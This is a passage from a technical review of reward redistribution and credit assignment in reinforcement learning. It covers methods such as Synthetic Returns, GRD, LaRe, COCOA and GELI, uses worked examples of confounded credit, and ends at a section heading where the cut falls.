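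Differences between successive predictions lack this advantage, even when the network's input includes the grip. For a skilled agent, the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.74 at the flourish and then to 0.80 at the grip, so the flourish gets 0.24 and the grip only 0.06. The sum-matching loss fits all the steps together, so an event gets no extra credit for coming first.

The regression needs enough episodes in which only one of the two events, the flourish or the firm grip, occurs. With N episodes, the standard error of the flourish's credit is about 1.33/√N, or 0.13 for 100 episodes. If the skilled agent made the flourish 99% of the time and the unskilled one 1%, the standard error for 100 episodes would be 0.40. If the flourish and the firm grip always occurred together, the data would not determine how to divide the 0.6 between them, and a minimum-norm fit would give each event 0.3.

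If the record omits the grip, regression cannot remove the flourish's credit, which is the whole difference between 0.74 and 0.26, or 0.48. A noisy record of the grip removes only part of that credit. If a camera identifies the grip correctly 90% of the time, its reading is exactly as good a sign of skill as the flourish is, and least squares gives each of them 0.29, however many episodes there are.

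Researchers can sometimes measure the common cause. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) spreads a weekly reward over 12 decisions. A person's step count after each decision reflects both the effect of the action and how active the person would have been anyway, so the method first regresses the count on baseline measurements and the action, and keeps only the part it attributes to the action. A second regression uses that part, along with other measurements, to fit decision rewards that add up to the weekly reward. The correction works only if the baseline measurements capture the person's usual activity.

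### Synthetic Returns

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* applies a joint regression to each reward as it arrives. It predicts the reward at step t from the current state and all earlier ones:

$$r_t\approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t}c(s_k)+b(s_t)$$

Here b(sₜ) is the reward predicted from the current state alone, and c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ) ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the earlier states' contributions count at this step. In the key task, the gate should open at the door, and c should be high for the state just after the agent takes the key.

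The agent then trains on α c(sₜ) + β rₜ, where α and β are fixed weights. Since c depends only on the current state, the agent gets the credit as soon as it takes the key. The design assumes that each state contributes to the reward at only one later state.

The paper tested the method on IMPALA, a policy-gradient agent that learns from many parallel copies of a task:

| Task | With synthetic returns | Without |
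|---|---|---|
| Chain | Solves it reliably | Fails |
| Catch, score at the end | 20 of 20 balls after 60 million steps | 13 of 20 on average after 200 million |
| Key-to-Door | Takes the key and opens the door | Collects apples but does not reliably take the key |
| Atari Skiing | Human level in under 1.5 billion steps | Does not learn |

In Chain, the agent moves left or right for ten steps and receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has visited a trigger state seven steps to the right of the start. The experiment prevented TD learning from carrying information about the final reward back to those ten steps, so only the synthetic returns could link the reward to them. The learned contribution c was large at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere.

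The method found the events that mattered in three tasks. In Catch, c rose at each successful catch and dipped slightly at each miss, even though the agent received its score only at the end. In Key-to-Door, c rose when the agent took the key and stayed close to zero while it collected apples. c also rose at the key in a variant where opening the door earned no reward but stopped a penalty of 1 per step.

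The Skiing result is less certain. The game penalises missed gates only at the end, and Agent57, the previous best agent, needed 43.5 billion steps to reach human level. But the reported curves are the best four of 40 runs with randomly chosen settings, and the paper reports large differences between runs. These curves show that the method can solve the game, but not how often it does.

The paper also acknowledges that when several earlier states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. The gate adds another ambiguity, since doubling every c and halving every g leaves the predictions unchanged. The agent's rewards also don't add up to the true return, because TD learning can credit a state for a reward that c has already counted. The method therefore lacks the guarantee that return-equivalent schemes have.

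One proposed solution, which the paper does not test, is to fit the states in order, so that each explains only what the earlier ones did not. This would give a unique answer but make the flourish problem worse. If the flourish is fitted first, it gets 0.48 and the grip gets about 0.22 of what remains, whereas a joint fit gives them 0 and 0.6.

### Learning which inputs affect the reward

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the causal structure of the task. Their method, generative return decomposition (GRD), learns an on-off switch for each possible link from a component of the state or action to the reward or to a component of the next state. The reward network receives only the inputs whose links to the reward are on, and trains on the sum-matching loss. A penalty on active links discourages unnecessary inputs.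 The policy receives only the state components that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

Zhang and colleagues state that the data identify both the hidden rewards and the causal links. This claim depends on several premises:

- The data include the full state, the action and the return, and no unrecorded factor affects more than one of the variables.
- The causal links and the reward function stay the same over time, and components of the state don't affect each other within a single step.
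- Random noise is independent and simply adds to each reward and to each component of the next state.
- Variables are statistically independent whenever the causal graph implies it (the *Markov condition*), and only then (*faithfulness*). Faithfulness rules out two effects that cancel exactly.

If the grip isn't recorded, the first premise fails, and the method would keep the flourish as a cause. If the grip is recorded but always occurs together with the flourish, the penalty favours keeping only one of them, and the returns give no evidence about which one to keep.

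The proof also has a gap. In the proof, the return is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and ridge regression gives the weights. But ridge regression gives a single answer for any data, whether or not that answer is correct, as in the earlier task with A or B followed by C or D. Identifying the rewards would also require the summed features to vary enough between episodes to determine every weight.

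GRD nevertheless outperformed RRD and IRCR on all eight simulated-robot tasks, with five runs each. On HalfCheetah it scored about 15,000, against 12,500 for the best of the others. On Ant, the predicted step rewards closely followed the hidden ones in the episodes that Zhang and colleagues plotted.

GRD's performance depends on how strongly it penalises links from the state to the reward. On Swimmer, it scored 159 after a million steps with no penalty, 262 with a moderate one and 158 with a strong one. The strong penalty left only 17% of the state components switched on. The scores with a penalty varied by roughly 90 points between runs.

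Ant's state has 111 components, 84 of which the simulator does not use. Adding noise to these after training did not affect GRD's policy but made the other methods' policies worse. This confirms that GRD's policy ignores irrelevant inputs. It is a weaker test of the step rewards because, unlike the flourish, those inputs did not predict success during training.

### Using a language model's knowledge of the task

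A person who knows what the tool is for would ignore the flourish without needing statistics. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply this kind of knowledge. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each state variable. GPT-4o then writes code that converts a state and action into a few factors relevant to performance, and a small network trained with the sum-matching loss turns these factors into step rewards.

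If the code includes the grip but omits the flourish, the reward model cannot credit the flourish, even if the two always occurred together in the data and no regression could separate their effects. But the method assumes that the factors contain everything the reward depends on. If the code omits the grip but keeps something that occurs with it, such as the agent's speed, the reward model credits that instead.

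In LaRe, GPT-4o writes several versions of the code and combines them into an improved one. LaRe then runs this version on randomly collected states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. This test catches programming errors, but working code can still contain the wrong factors.

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, instead use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to identify the earlier events in each finished episode that explain each outcome and give each event a weight. A fixed rule then divides the outcome's reward among those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this for each of those events in turn, so the reward can move back through a chain of causes.

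In one example from Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, an episode ends with a reward of 4. The first round of explanations moves this reward to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The second round moves part of it to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which made the later achievements possible.

The rule preserves the episode's total reward even when the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If a task needs two keys and the explanation names only the first, no reward follows the second key. Liu and colleagues identified this problem with rewards that depend on later steps.

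In Crafter with one reward at the end, the method did about as well as LaRe when episodes lasted at most 150 steps and got about twice LaRe's return when they could last 1,000. PPO alone hardly improved on random play. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to make new ones, Corcoll and colleagues also tested an explainer that knew the true recipes. On the harder recipes, the language model's explanations led to nearly the same return as the true ones, while LaRe barely learned. This is good evidence that the explanations named useful events, although the comparison measured returns and did not count wrong attributions. Everyday knowledge, such as what a pickaxe is for, also helps in both games.

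The results for real recommendation data are harder to interpret. On KuaiRand, a set of video-viewing records, Corcoll and colleagues compared six prompts with LaRe and with equal weights for all training examples. One prompt gave the largest gain in AUC, a measure of how well a model tells liked videos from skipped ones, at about 2 percentage points. LaRe changed the ranking of the top videos most.

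They also trained a recommender for a streaming service to favour recommendations that the language model connected to many later events. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new model reproduced 3.75 times as many of the recommendations in a held-out log, and 3.86 times as many of those that were followed by another stream. Nearly all of the gain came from matching the log more often, since the share of reproduced recommendations followed by a stream rose by only about 3% (3.86/3.75).

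User activity can confound an explanation that links recommendations to later events. Active users have more later events to link, whatever the service recommends to them. Replaying old records cannot remove this problem, because the records don't show what the same users would have done after a different recommendation.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

*Counterfactual contribution analysis* (COCOA), from Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, measures how much an action changes the probability of a particular reward. Its contribution coefficient for action a in state s and a later outcome u is

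$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and p(a|s,u) is the probability that it took the action, given that u came later. In the key task, the agent takes the key half the time but has taken it in every successful episode, so the coefficient for taking the key is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1. For leaving the key, it is −1. A left turn in the corridor is as common in successful episodes as in all episodes, so its coefficient is 0. COCOA multiplies each later reward by these coefficients when it updates the policy, and doesn't produce a separate set of step rewards.

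An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, used the later state as the outcome u. In Key-to-Door, every later state shows whether the agent took the key, so the method credits the key decision even for rewards from apples. Meulemans and colleagues call this a *spurious contribution*. Such contributions average out over many episodes but add noise. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, all the actions appear to have contributed, and the method reduces to the basic policy gradient.

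COCOA uses either the reward itself or learned features of the rewarding object as the outcome u. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the average update is correct if u determines the distribution of the reward and the coefficients are exact. In practice, a neural network has to learn the coefficients by predicting the action from the state and the outcome.

One test of COCOA used a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between the key and the door. The task was small enough to calculate the exact policy gradient, so each method's error could be measured directly. With exact coefficients, COCOA learned as fast as a method given the exact action values, while hindsight credit assignment did barely better than the basic policy gradient. COCOA still did best when networks had to learn these quantities. When some apples had the same value as the treasure, the version of COCOA that used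 only the size of the reward did worse because it could not tell them apart. The version with learned features did not have this problem.

Mixing data from several policies can still confound COCOA. In the flourish example, 74% of successful episodes contain the flourish but only 50% of all episodes do, so the coefficient is 0.74/0.5 − 1 = 0.48. For the skilled agent alone, both figures are 90% and the coefficient is 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore train on episodes from the current policy.

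They also give the network the policy's action probabilities as an extra input, to help it adapt as the policy changes. In the flourish example, this input would remove the confounding even from mixed data. If the input already shows that an agent makes the flourish 90% of the time, seeing the flourish adds no information about the agent's skill. This requires a record of the probabilities, which human demonstrations don't provide.

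The method also cannot separate the treasure from the apples if the agent sees only a single final score that combines them. If that score is a continuous number that differs in every episode, it may identify the whole episode, and the spurious contributions reappear. Meulemans and colleagues raise this concern about continuous rewards in general and suggest treating the rewards as noisy so that different states can share an outcome.

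### Why good predictions and better policies are not enough

The flourish is useless, yet it predicts returns well. Always predicting a success rate of 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Knowing which agent is acting reduces the error to 0.16, and predicting from the flourish reduces it to 0.192, which is 64% of that improvement. The flourish predicts equally well on new episodes from the same two agents, so a standard held-out test does not reveal the mistake. The model fails only when behaviour changes. If the unskilled agent starts making the flourish every time, its predicted success rate rises to 0.74, but its actual success rate stays at 0.20.

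A policy can also improve when the credit is wrong. With the noisy camera, the model assigns 0.29 each to the flourish and the grip. An agent that maximises these rewards does both and succeeds 80% of the time, the same rate as with perfect credit. The mistake affects performance only if the flourish carries a penalty. If the penalty were 0.1, the agent would still perform the flourish and lose 0.1 in every episode.

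In published results, methods have also learned tasks well without getting all the credit right. In the task with a skill branch and a luck branch, only Li and colleagues' method assigned fully correct credit, but several others learned the task as well or better when the rewards had no added noise. Qu and colleagues report that policies trained with LaRe outperformed policies trained on the true step rewards in some tasks, so a higher score doesn't show that the learned rewards are closer to the true ones.

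### Tests that can expose spurious credit

The most direct test is a task in which the researcher sets what causes success. On the luck branch of Li and colleagues' task, only the advantage and their own method gave the useless final action zero credit, while RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and COCOA gave it nonzero credit. RUDDER's result need not be a fitting error, because even an optimal redistribution rewards luck. The test therefore has to specify whether the correct credit includes luck.

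A definition of credit also has to specify what the action is compared with. Li and colleagues calculated credit for a 13-step path on which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. When the comparison was with an agent acting at random, all the steps had similar credit, because each was necessary. When it was with an agent that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, taking the key and opening the door kept their credit, but the steps after the door had almost none.

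To test specifically for confounding, a researcher could add a decoy, such as a light that flashes in 90% of episodes with a firm grip and 10% of the others, and measure how much credit it gets. The light has to depend on the grip rather than the outcome, because otherwise it would also carry information about luck, and even a correct regression would credit it. Making the light a better sign of the grip shows how much confounding the method can handle. Switching the light on at random in new episodes shows whether the predicted return changes with it. The apples in Key-to-Door are an easier decoy, because they are available whether or not the agent took the key.

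With a simulator, the researcher can also replace an action and rerun the episode. Suppose the skilled agent plays 100 episodes with the flourish and 100 without. The difference in success rates has a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to rule out an effect of 0.24. Reusing the same random events in each pair of runs makes the test far more precise, because luck then affects both runs equally. For two outcomes with variance σ² and correlation ρ, Li and colleagues give the variance of the difference as 2σ²(1 − ρ). In the flourish example, every pair of runs would end the same way, so ρ is 1 and the variance is 0.

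Replacing one action at a time can miss a cause that has a substitute. If either of two keys opens the door and the agent picks up both, replacing one pickup doesn't change the outcome, but replacing both makes the agent fail. The test therefore also has to replace actions in combination, as Shapley value calculations do.

Comparing step rewards with hidden true ones, as on the locomotion benchmark, suits tasks in which each step earns its own reward. In the key task, this comparison would penalise a model that correctly moves the credit from the door to the key. For language models, human labels for individual steps can serve much the same purpose as the hidden rewards. Average error can also hide confounding. The flourish and the grip occur without each other in only a tenth of the episodes, so a researcher should measure the error on those episodes separately.

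## Scoring unlabelled episodes and training a policy

A reward model can also label episodes that nobody has scored. This matters most in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new actions. In healthcare and robotics, for example, new trials can be expensive or unethical, but many recordings may already exist. If a few have scores, a reward model can train on those and assign step rewards to the rest.

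### Episode labels and step labels for a robot arm

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of label on four tasks for a simulated robot arm. Some methods received a set of episodes known to succeed, while others received far fewer episodes but with a correct label for every step. The true reward was 1 at steps where the task was solved and 0 at all others. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for training the reward model, which worked from camera images.

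A success label means only that at least one step in the episode deserves a reward. It does not give the episode's return, so the sum-matching loss does not apply. The methods instead give each step a provisional label and train a classifier on those labels. The simplest rule labels every step of a known success 1 and every step of an unlabelled episode 0, although many unlabelled episodes also succeed.

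This rule gives too much reward to idle steps. Suppose all episodes have the same length, half of the unlabelled ones succeed, and training gives equal weight to the known successes and the unlabelled episodes. The opening steps look alike in both sets, so the best classifier outputs ½ for them. Steps where the task is solved are twice as common in the known successes as in the unlabelled episodes, so it outputs ⅔ for those. An arm that has done nothing yet would therefore receive three quarters as much reward per step as one that has finished the task.

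Konyushkova and colleagues proposed a time-based rule that labels the steps of a known success 0 up to a fixed moment and 1 afterwards, so the opening steps are labelled 0 in both sets. A refined version splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half, uses each classifier to relabel the other half, and repeats.

Each experiment used three random seeds. Policies that imitated the known successes scored between a third and two thirds as much as policies trained on the true rewards. The refined method was among the best in every task, and its policies sometimes scored close to those trained on the true rewards. Step labels led to similar scores with far fewer episodes, but only when the classifier also trained on the unlabelled episodes, treating all their steps as failures. When it did, using eight times as many step labels made almost no difference. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude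 that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes but help when there are only 20 to 50.

| Task | Known successes | Training episodes with step labels | Validation episodes with step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

The last column weakens that conclusion. Konyushkova and colleagues used the validation episodes to choose between reward models and to set when labels switch from 0 to 1. Those episodes had step labels, so the episode-label methods also depended on step labels, and they used them for more episodes than the step-label methods trained on.

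The validation scores were a useful but imperfect guide to the quality of the final policy. Reward models that were very accurate at classifying steps reliably led to good policies, but some inaccurate ones did too.

How much a bad reward model hurts also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. The main experiments used critic-regularised regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. Konyushkova and colleagues also tried D4PG, which trains the policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value. With the true rewards, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks and low ones on the other two. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR's results stayed close to those with the true rewards. They attribute this to CRR using the rewards only to estimate values and otherwise staying close to the recorded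 actions. This fits the earlier warning that a policy can drift towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, although they didn't measure which steps received too much reward.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An offline agent can protect itself by distrusting rewards that the data barely determine. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, do this one step at a time. Their method, PARTED, fits a reward function for each time step by least squares with a ridge penalty. It then estimates action values backwards from the last step, and at each step h it subtracts a multiple of

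$$b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\Phi_h(s,a)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Phi_h(s,a)}$$

Here Φₕ(s, a) holds the features of that step and zeros for every other step, and Σ corresponds to the matrix Z in the confidence bound of Efroni and colleagues. The penalty is thus the confidence width of a single step. A second penalty covers uncertainty about the next state, which PARTED estimates in a separate regression.

Judging steps separately creates a problem that judging whole episodes does not. In the two-step task with choices A or B and then C or D, the totals cannot determine k. With a ridge penalty of strength L, the squared width for A alone therefore stays above 1/(4L) however many episodes the data contain. Xu and colleagues set L close to 1 and multiply the width by more than 3H in their main theorem. With plain visit counts as features, the resulting penalty on each step would exceed H, the largest possible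 return. PARTED raises negative values to zero, so all four choices would tie.

Their guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the features of whole episodes vary in every direction, which plain visit counts never do. So a data set can contain every possible episode many times and still not qualify as well explored.

When the assumption holds and the rewards and transitions are linear in d features, PARTED falls short of the best policy by at most about dH³/√N after N episodes. The bound for the comparable method with step rewards is dH²/√N, so reaching the same guarantee from totals takes H² times as many episodes. Ren and Xie, who judge whole policies in a somewhat different setting, need only about H times the known minimum number of episodes for step rewards, so some of the extra episodes PARTED needs are probably due to the method or its analysis.

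### Are step labels worth their cost?

Jia and colleagues turn their error bound for least-squares reward models into a simple method. They split the scored episodes into two halves, fit a reward model to the first, and use it to label every step of the second. Any offline algorithm that requires step rewards can then train a policy on the labelled half. The policy falls short of the best one by at most that algorithm's error plus a term of the same order as the error bound. The method does not use the scores in the second half, so the same argument covers a data set in which most episodes have no score, provided that one policy collected all the episodes.

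Their conclusion is that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors that grow as a power of H. This goes against the common view that the cost grows exponentially with H. But the result has conditions beyond those of the error bound itself:

- The coverage number c has to hold for every policy that the offline algorithm might choose, because the reward model is fixed before the policy is known. A pessimistic version, which fits a separate reward model for each policy, only needs data that cover the best policy.
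- The offline algorithm has to work well with step rewards on the same data. The recipe adds nothing to its coverage.
- States must not record everything that came before. If they do, covering a state means covering the whole path to it, and the advantage over whole-sequence coverage disappears.

The last condition limits a remedy from the section on sequence models. If a reward depends on earlier events, adding those events to the state makes the reward Markov again. Recording whether the agent has a key at most doubles the number of states, but recording every earlier choice would make c grow exponentially with H. In the earlier example of a policy that always takes the rarer of two actions, c would then be 10^H instead of 10.

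A polynomial bound in H can still require many episodes. With H = 100, c = 10 and log(|ℛ|/δ) = 10, the bound H^{3/2}√(c·log(|ℛ|/δ)/N) falls to 0.1 only after ten billion scored episodes. The theorem rules out an exponential gap between episode labels and step labels, but it doesn't show that 200 episode labels can replace 20 episodes with step labels.

Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, extend their results to data in which a person only picks the better of two episodes. Ren and Xie replace the squared error with a logistic loss and keep the same growth with H, apart from constants that depend on how people choose. One such constant in Jia and colleagues' bound is V·e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible return. It is about 110,000 at V = 5. The constant is this large because a person almost always prefers the much better of two episodes, so these choices carry little information.

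### When the policy changes the data

An online agent can check its reward model by acting on it, because every round of the loop in the first section produces newly scored episodes. An algorithm that also reuses old steps has to relabel them after each reward model update, because their stored step rewards are out of date.

The episodes kept in the store affect what the model learns. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on the simulated robot Walker2d. The first kept only the most recent episodes, and the second also kept the best episodes so far. The third kept a longer history and sampled it so that low, middling and high returns appeared equally often. All three worked reasonably well, and keeping the best episodes worked best.

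The loop corrects overestimated step rewards because the policy learns to favor those steps. Suppose a robot earns 2 per step for walking and nothing for an odd crouch. One stored episode contains 990 steps of walking and 10 of crouching, and a lucky push adds 50 points, so its return is 2,030. If the model already predicts the correct reward for walking, it fits the extra 50 by assigning the crouch a reward of 5 per step. The policy then learns to crouch for all 1,000 steps, for a predicted return of 5,000 and an actual return of 0.

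A single score for such an episode is enough to fix the model. Write x for the number of crouching steps in an episode and y for the part of its return that walking doesn't explain. The least-squares reward for a crouch is then

$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{10\cdot 50+1000\cdot 0}{10^2+1000^2}\approx 0.0005$$

The new episode has 10,000 times the weight of the old one because it contains 100 times as many crouches. In practice the correction takes longer, because a neural network that samples four of 1,000 stored episodes per update would train on the new episode about once in 250 updates, and the policy continues to train on the old reward in the meantime. Once the network has learned the correction, the policy still has to unlearn the crouch, and it may then find another posture whose predicted reward is too high.

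The loop does not correct underestimated rewards in the same way. If the crouch were worth 5 and the model gave it 0, the policy would avoid it and so collect no scores that could correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues built their counterexample to fitting first and exploring second from errors that persist for lack of informative episodes. An online agent can therefore benefit from adding the confidence width to its predictions, while an offline agent should subtract it. An online overestimate leads to a few bad episodes that provide the data to correct it, but an offline agent collects no new data.

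Earlier sections described online agents that failed on learned rewards in CliffWalking and in the Atari game Hero. Neither experiment measured how long a step's reward stayed too high after new scores arrived.

### Discounting can reverse the ranking of two plans

A reward model that fits the returns perfectly can still lead an agent that discounts rewards to choose the worse plan. Ren and colleagues fit step rewards to undiscounted returns, then train the policy with standard algorithms, which maximise a discounted sum. Suppose one plan has a return of 1, all assigned by the model to step 99, and another has a return of 0.5, all assigned to step 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted returns are 0.37 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the worse plan. In this example, a gap of 69 steps is enough to reverse the ranking.

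Both credits could be correct. The first plan might really earn its reward at step 99, in which case the model's error e would be zero. Return equivalence guarantees the same best policy only when rewards are summed without discounting.

The original late score can be safer in this respect. If all episodes have the same length, both scores arrive at the last step and discounting shrinks them by the same factor, so the better plan still ranks higher. Dividing each return equally among the steps also preserves the ranking. Over 100 steps, the two discounted sums are 0.63 and 0.32. The reversal appears only when the model credits different plans at different times, as good credit assignment does.

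Sun and Ding (2026), in *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, prove that a redistribution is safe under discounting if it preserves discounted sums. Divide each episode into segments that do not overlap. For a segment of n steps that starts at step t, the new rewards r̂ and the original rewards r must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j}=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{j}\,r_{t+j}$$

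Multiplying both sides by the discount at the start of each segment and summing over the segments shows that redistribution leaves every episode's discounted return unchanged. Every policy therefore keeps its discounted value, and the same policies remain optimal.

A reward has to shrink when it moves to an earlier step, because moving the full amount would make early credit too valuable. If both plans receive their scores at step 99, moving the credit to step 0 reduces them from 1 and 0.5 to 0.37 and 0.18, and the better plan still scores higher.

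The rule preserves the discounted value of the original task, which may not be what the designer wants. When episodes differ in length, a score of 0.5 after 30 steps counts as much as a score of 1 after 99. To preserve undiscounted returns, a designer could fit the step rewards so that their discounted sum equals the undiscounted return. A return of 1 credited at step 99 would then need a step reward of 2.7, and the model would need the time step as an input, because the reward for the same action would depend on when it was taken.

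Sun and Ding tested their method on a simulated cluster of 10,000 GPUs that runs language models and adjusts its power use to help balance an electricity grid. The cluster makes a scheduling decision every 50 milliseconds, but feedback on how well it tracked the grid's signal arrives only every two seconds. Each two-second segment therefore has 40 steps. An attention network takes the whole segment and its total reward as input and assigns a reward to each step. These step rewards train the scheduling policies.

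The cluster averaged 0.93 on the grid operator PJM's performance score with redistribution and 0.80 without it. Its worst five-minute score rose from 0.74, just below the 0.75 that PJM requires in qualification tests, to 0.91. The method also did better than equal shares and a version of RUDDER. Sun and Ding did not compare discounted with undiscounted fitting, but the difference would be modest in segments of 40 steps, since even at γ = 0.99 a reward moved from the last step to the first keeps 68% of its size.

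Because the network only approximates the required equality, Sun and Ding also bound the error in a policy's value. The bound is a constant times the number of segments, divided by the fourth root of the number of training updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. But they assume that the fitting error falls at a certain rate. They also apply that error to every policy, including policies whose episodes the network has never seen, so the bound doesn't account for the problem of coverage.

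Their network also receives the segment's total as an input, so it can match that total without identifying which decisions mattered. Its step rewards can also depend on later steps in the segment, so part of an action's effect can appear in rewards from before the action. The averages in the proof are still correct, but a learner that ignores those earlier rewards can miss that part of the effect, as in the two-room example with keys.

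### Adding back the part the model missed

An online agent that has a score for each new episode can correct the policy update directly. Liu and colleagues add the *residual*, the part of the return that the step rewards fail to explain. With G for an episode's return, Ĝ for the sum of its step rewards, and J and Ĵ for their averages under the policy, the corrected update is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[(G-\hat G)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\nabla_\theta\hat J$$

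To see why it is unbiased, apply the basic policy-gradient formula from the first section to the step rewards:

$$\nabla_\theta\hat J=\mathbb E\Big[\hat G\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Adding the two terms cancels Ĝ and leaves only the true return G, so the average update is correct however bad the reward model is.

The step rewards still reduce the noise. As long as each one depends only on the steps so far, the update for an action can ignore the rewards before it. The number that multiplies the term for action aₜ is then

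$$(G-\hat G)+\sum_{k\ge t}\hat r_k\;=\;G-\sum_{k<t}\hat r_k$$

The agent therefore uses the true return minus the rewards already assigned to earlier steps, much as it does with RUDDER's end-of-episode correction. The predicted reward for step t cancels out. If a model wrongly assigns 0.3 to a left turn at the tenth step of the corridor, the uncorrected update keeps reinforcing that turn, but the corrected update for the turn does not depend on the 0.3.

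This protection brings back some of the noise that good step rewards remove. Take the key task in which the door jams one time in five, with a model that correctly gives 0.8 for the key and nothing elsewhere. The residual is +0.2 when the door opens and −0.8 when it jams, and it multiplies the term for every step in the corridor. The calculation from the first section gives the following noise, measured as variance divided by the square of the useful push towards the key:

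| Policy update | Noise |
|---|---|
| True return only | 249 |
| Step rewards plus residual | 51 |
| Step rewards alone | 1 |

With this model, the agent needs about 50 times as many episodes with the correction as without it. That is still a fifth as many as it would need with no reward model. If the model is misleading, no number of episodes would remove the error from the uncorrected update.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction on Walker2d with five random seeds. They trained the reward model at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 to vary how well it fitted the returns. Learning was more robust with the correction, and they conclude that the correction is needed. They also report that learning works reasonably well with or without the correction when the model fits the returns closely, as the formula predicts, because the residual is then small. One robot and two learning rates are limited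 evidence, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of removing bias from the harm from extra noise.

The proof also assumes that the reward model does not depend on the episodes in the current batch. The full algorithm violates this assumption because Liu and colleagues add each batch to the store before they update the model, but this matters little if the store is large. Both terms must also use undiscounted sums. If the agent discounts the step rewards, a model that matches every return exactly has a residual of zero, so nothing offsets the discount and the agent still prefers the plan worth 0.5 at step 0 to the plan worth 1 at step 99.

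Finally, the residual requires a true score for every episode in the update, and those episodes must come from the current policy. The correction therefore cannot be used on unscored recordings like those of the robot arm.

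## Step rewards for language models from a single rating or final answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The return is often a single score for the whole answer, based on a person's rating or a check of the final answer. Inferring step rewards for a long answer is therefore the same problem as inferring them for a long robot episode with one score. The steps can be tokens, lines of reasoning or turns of a conversation.

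In text generation, unlike most earlier tasks, the state contains everything written so far, so a reward can depend on the whole history and still be Markov. Having the full history in the state brings back the risk of last-step collapse and violates a condition of the theorem that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels.

Second, adding a chosen token to the text involves no chance. When a model writes alone, the luck term in the optimal redistribution is therefore zero, and the correct reward for each token is its advantage, apart from the starting value. In a conversation, the other speaker's replies reintroduce chance.

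### Faces as a guide to splitting a rating

GELI, the method in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, splits one rating of a whole conversation among its turns. Its data are 1,656 video conversations, about half an hour long on average, after which participants rated how positive they had felt overall. A small language model reads the words and predicts a reward r̂ₜ for each turn. With G for the rating, the training loss is

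$$\lambda\Big(G-\sum_t\hat r_t\Big)^2+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1T\sum_t(\hat r_t-y_t)^2$$

Here yₜ is 1 if a classifier detects a positive expression on the listener's face in response to the turn, and 0 otherwise. RRD estimates the first term from a sample of turns. The loss could also use tone of voice, but the main experiments use only facial expressions.

If every turn's reward could be set freely, setting the derivative to zero would give r̂ₜ = yₜ + c, with the same c for every turn. Suppose a conversation has 100 turns, 30 positive facial reactions and a rating of 70. If the first term dominates, c is about 0.4, so a turn with a positive reaction gets 1.4 and any other turn gets 0.4. The reactions determine the differences between turns, and the rest of the rating is spread evenly. In practice the model's only input is the words, so it learns how listeners usually react to them.

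The summed rewards match the ratings only roughly. Predicting the average rating for every conversation gives a mean squared error of 245, while GELI's error is 177. RRD without faces does slightly better, at 172, but it gives nearly the same reward to every turn, as expected from its penalty for uneven rewards. RUDDER and IRCR both do worse than the constant prediction, with errors of 286 and 394.

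The researchers then used the turn rewards to train LLaMA-2, an open language model, with PPO. Crowd workers judged its replies on eight qualities. The table shows how often they found that a reply had four of them, in per cent:

| Replies from | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 without this training | 31 | 27 | 28 | 80 |
| Trained with the rating only | 21 | 16 | 11 | 69 |
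| Trained with faces only | 23 | 25 | 26 | 90 |
| Trained with both | 40 | 44 | 42 | 81 |
| The real speaker | 16 | 16 | 17 | 85 |

Training on the decomposed rating alone made the model worse on all eight qualities. Adding faces made it better than the original model on all eight, though only barely for sensible replies. Each trained model's row comes from a single training run. The real speakers' low scores suggest that the judges preferred long, enthusiastic replies to the short ones people often give, so these gains may not carry over to real conversations.

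### Attention weights and the sign of the reward

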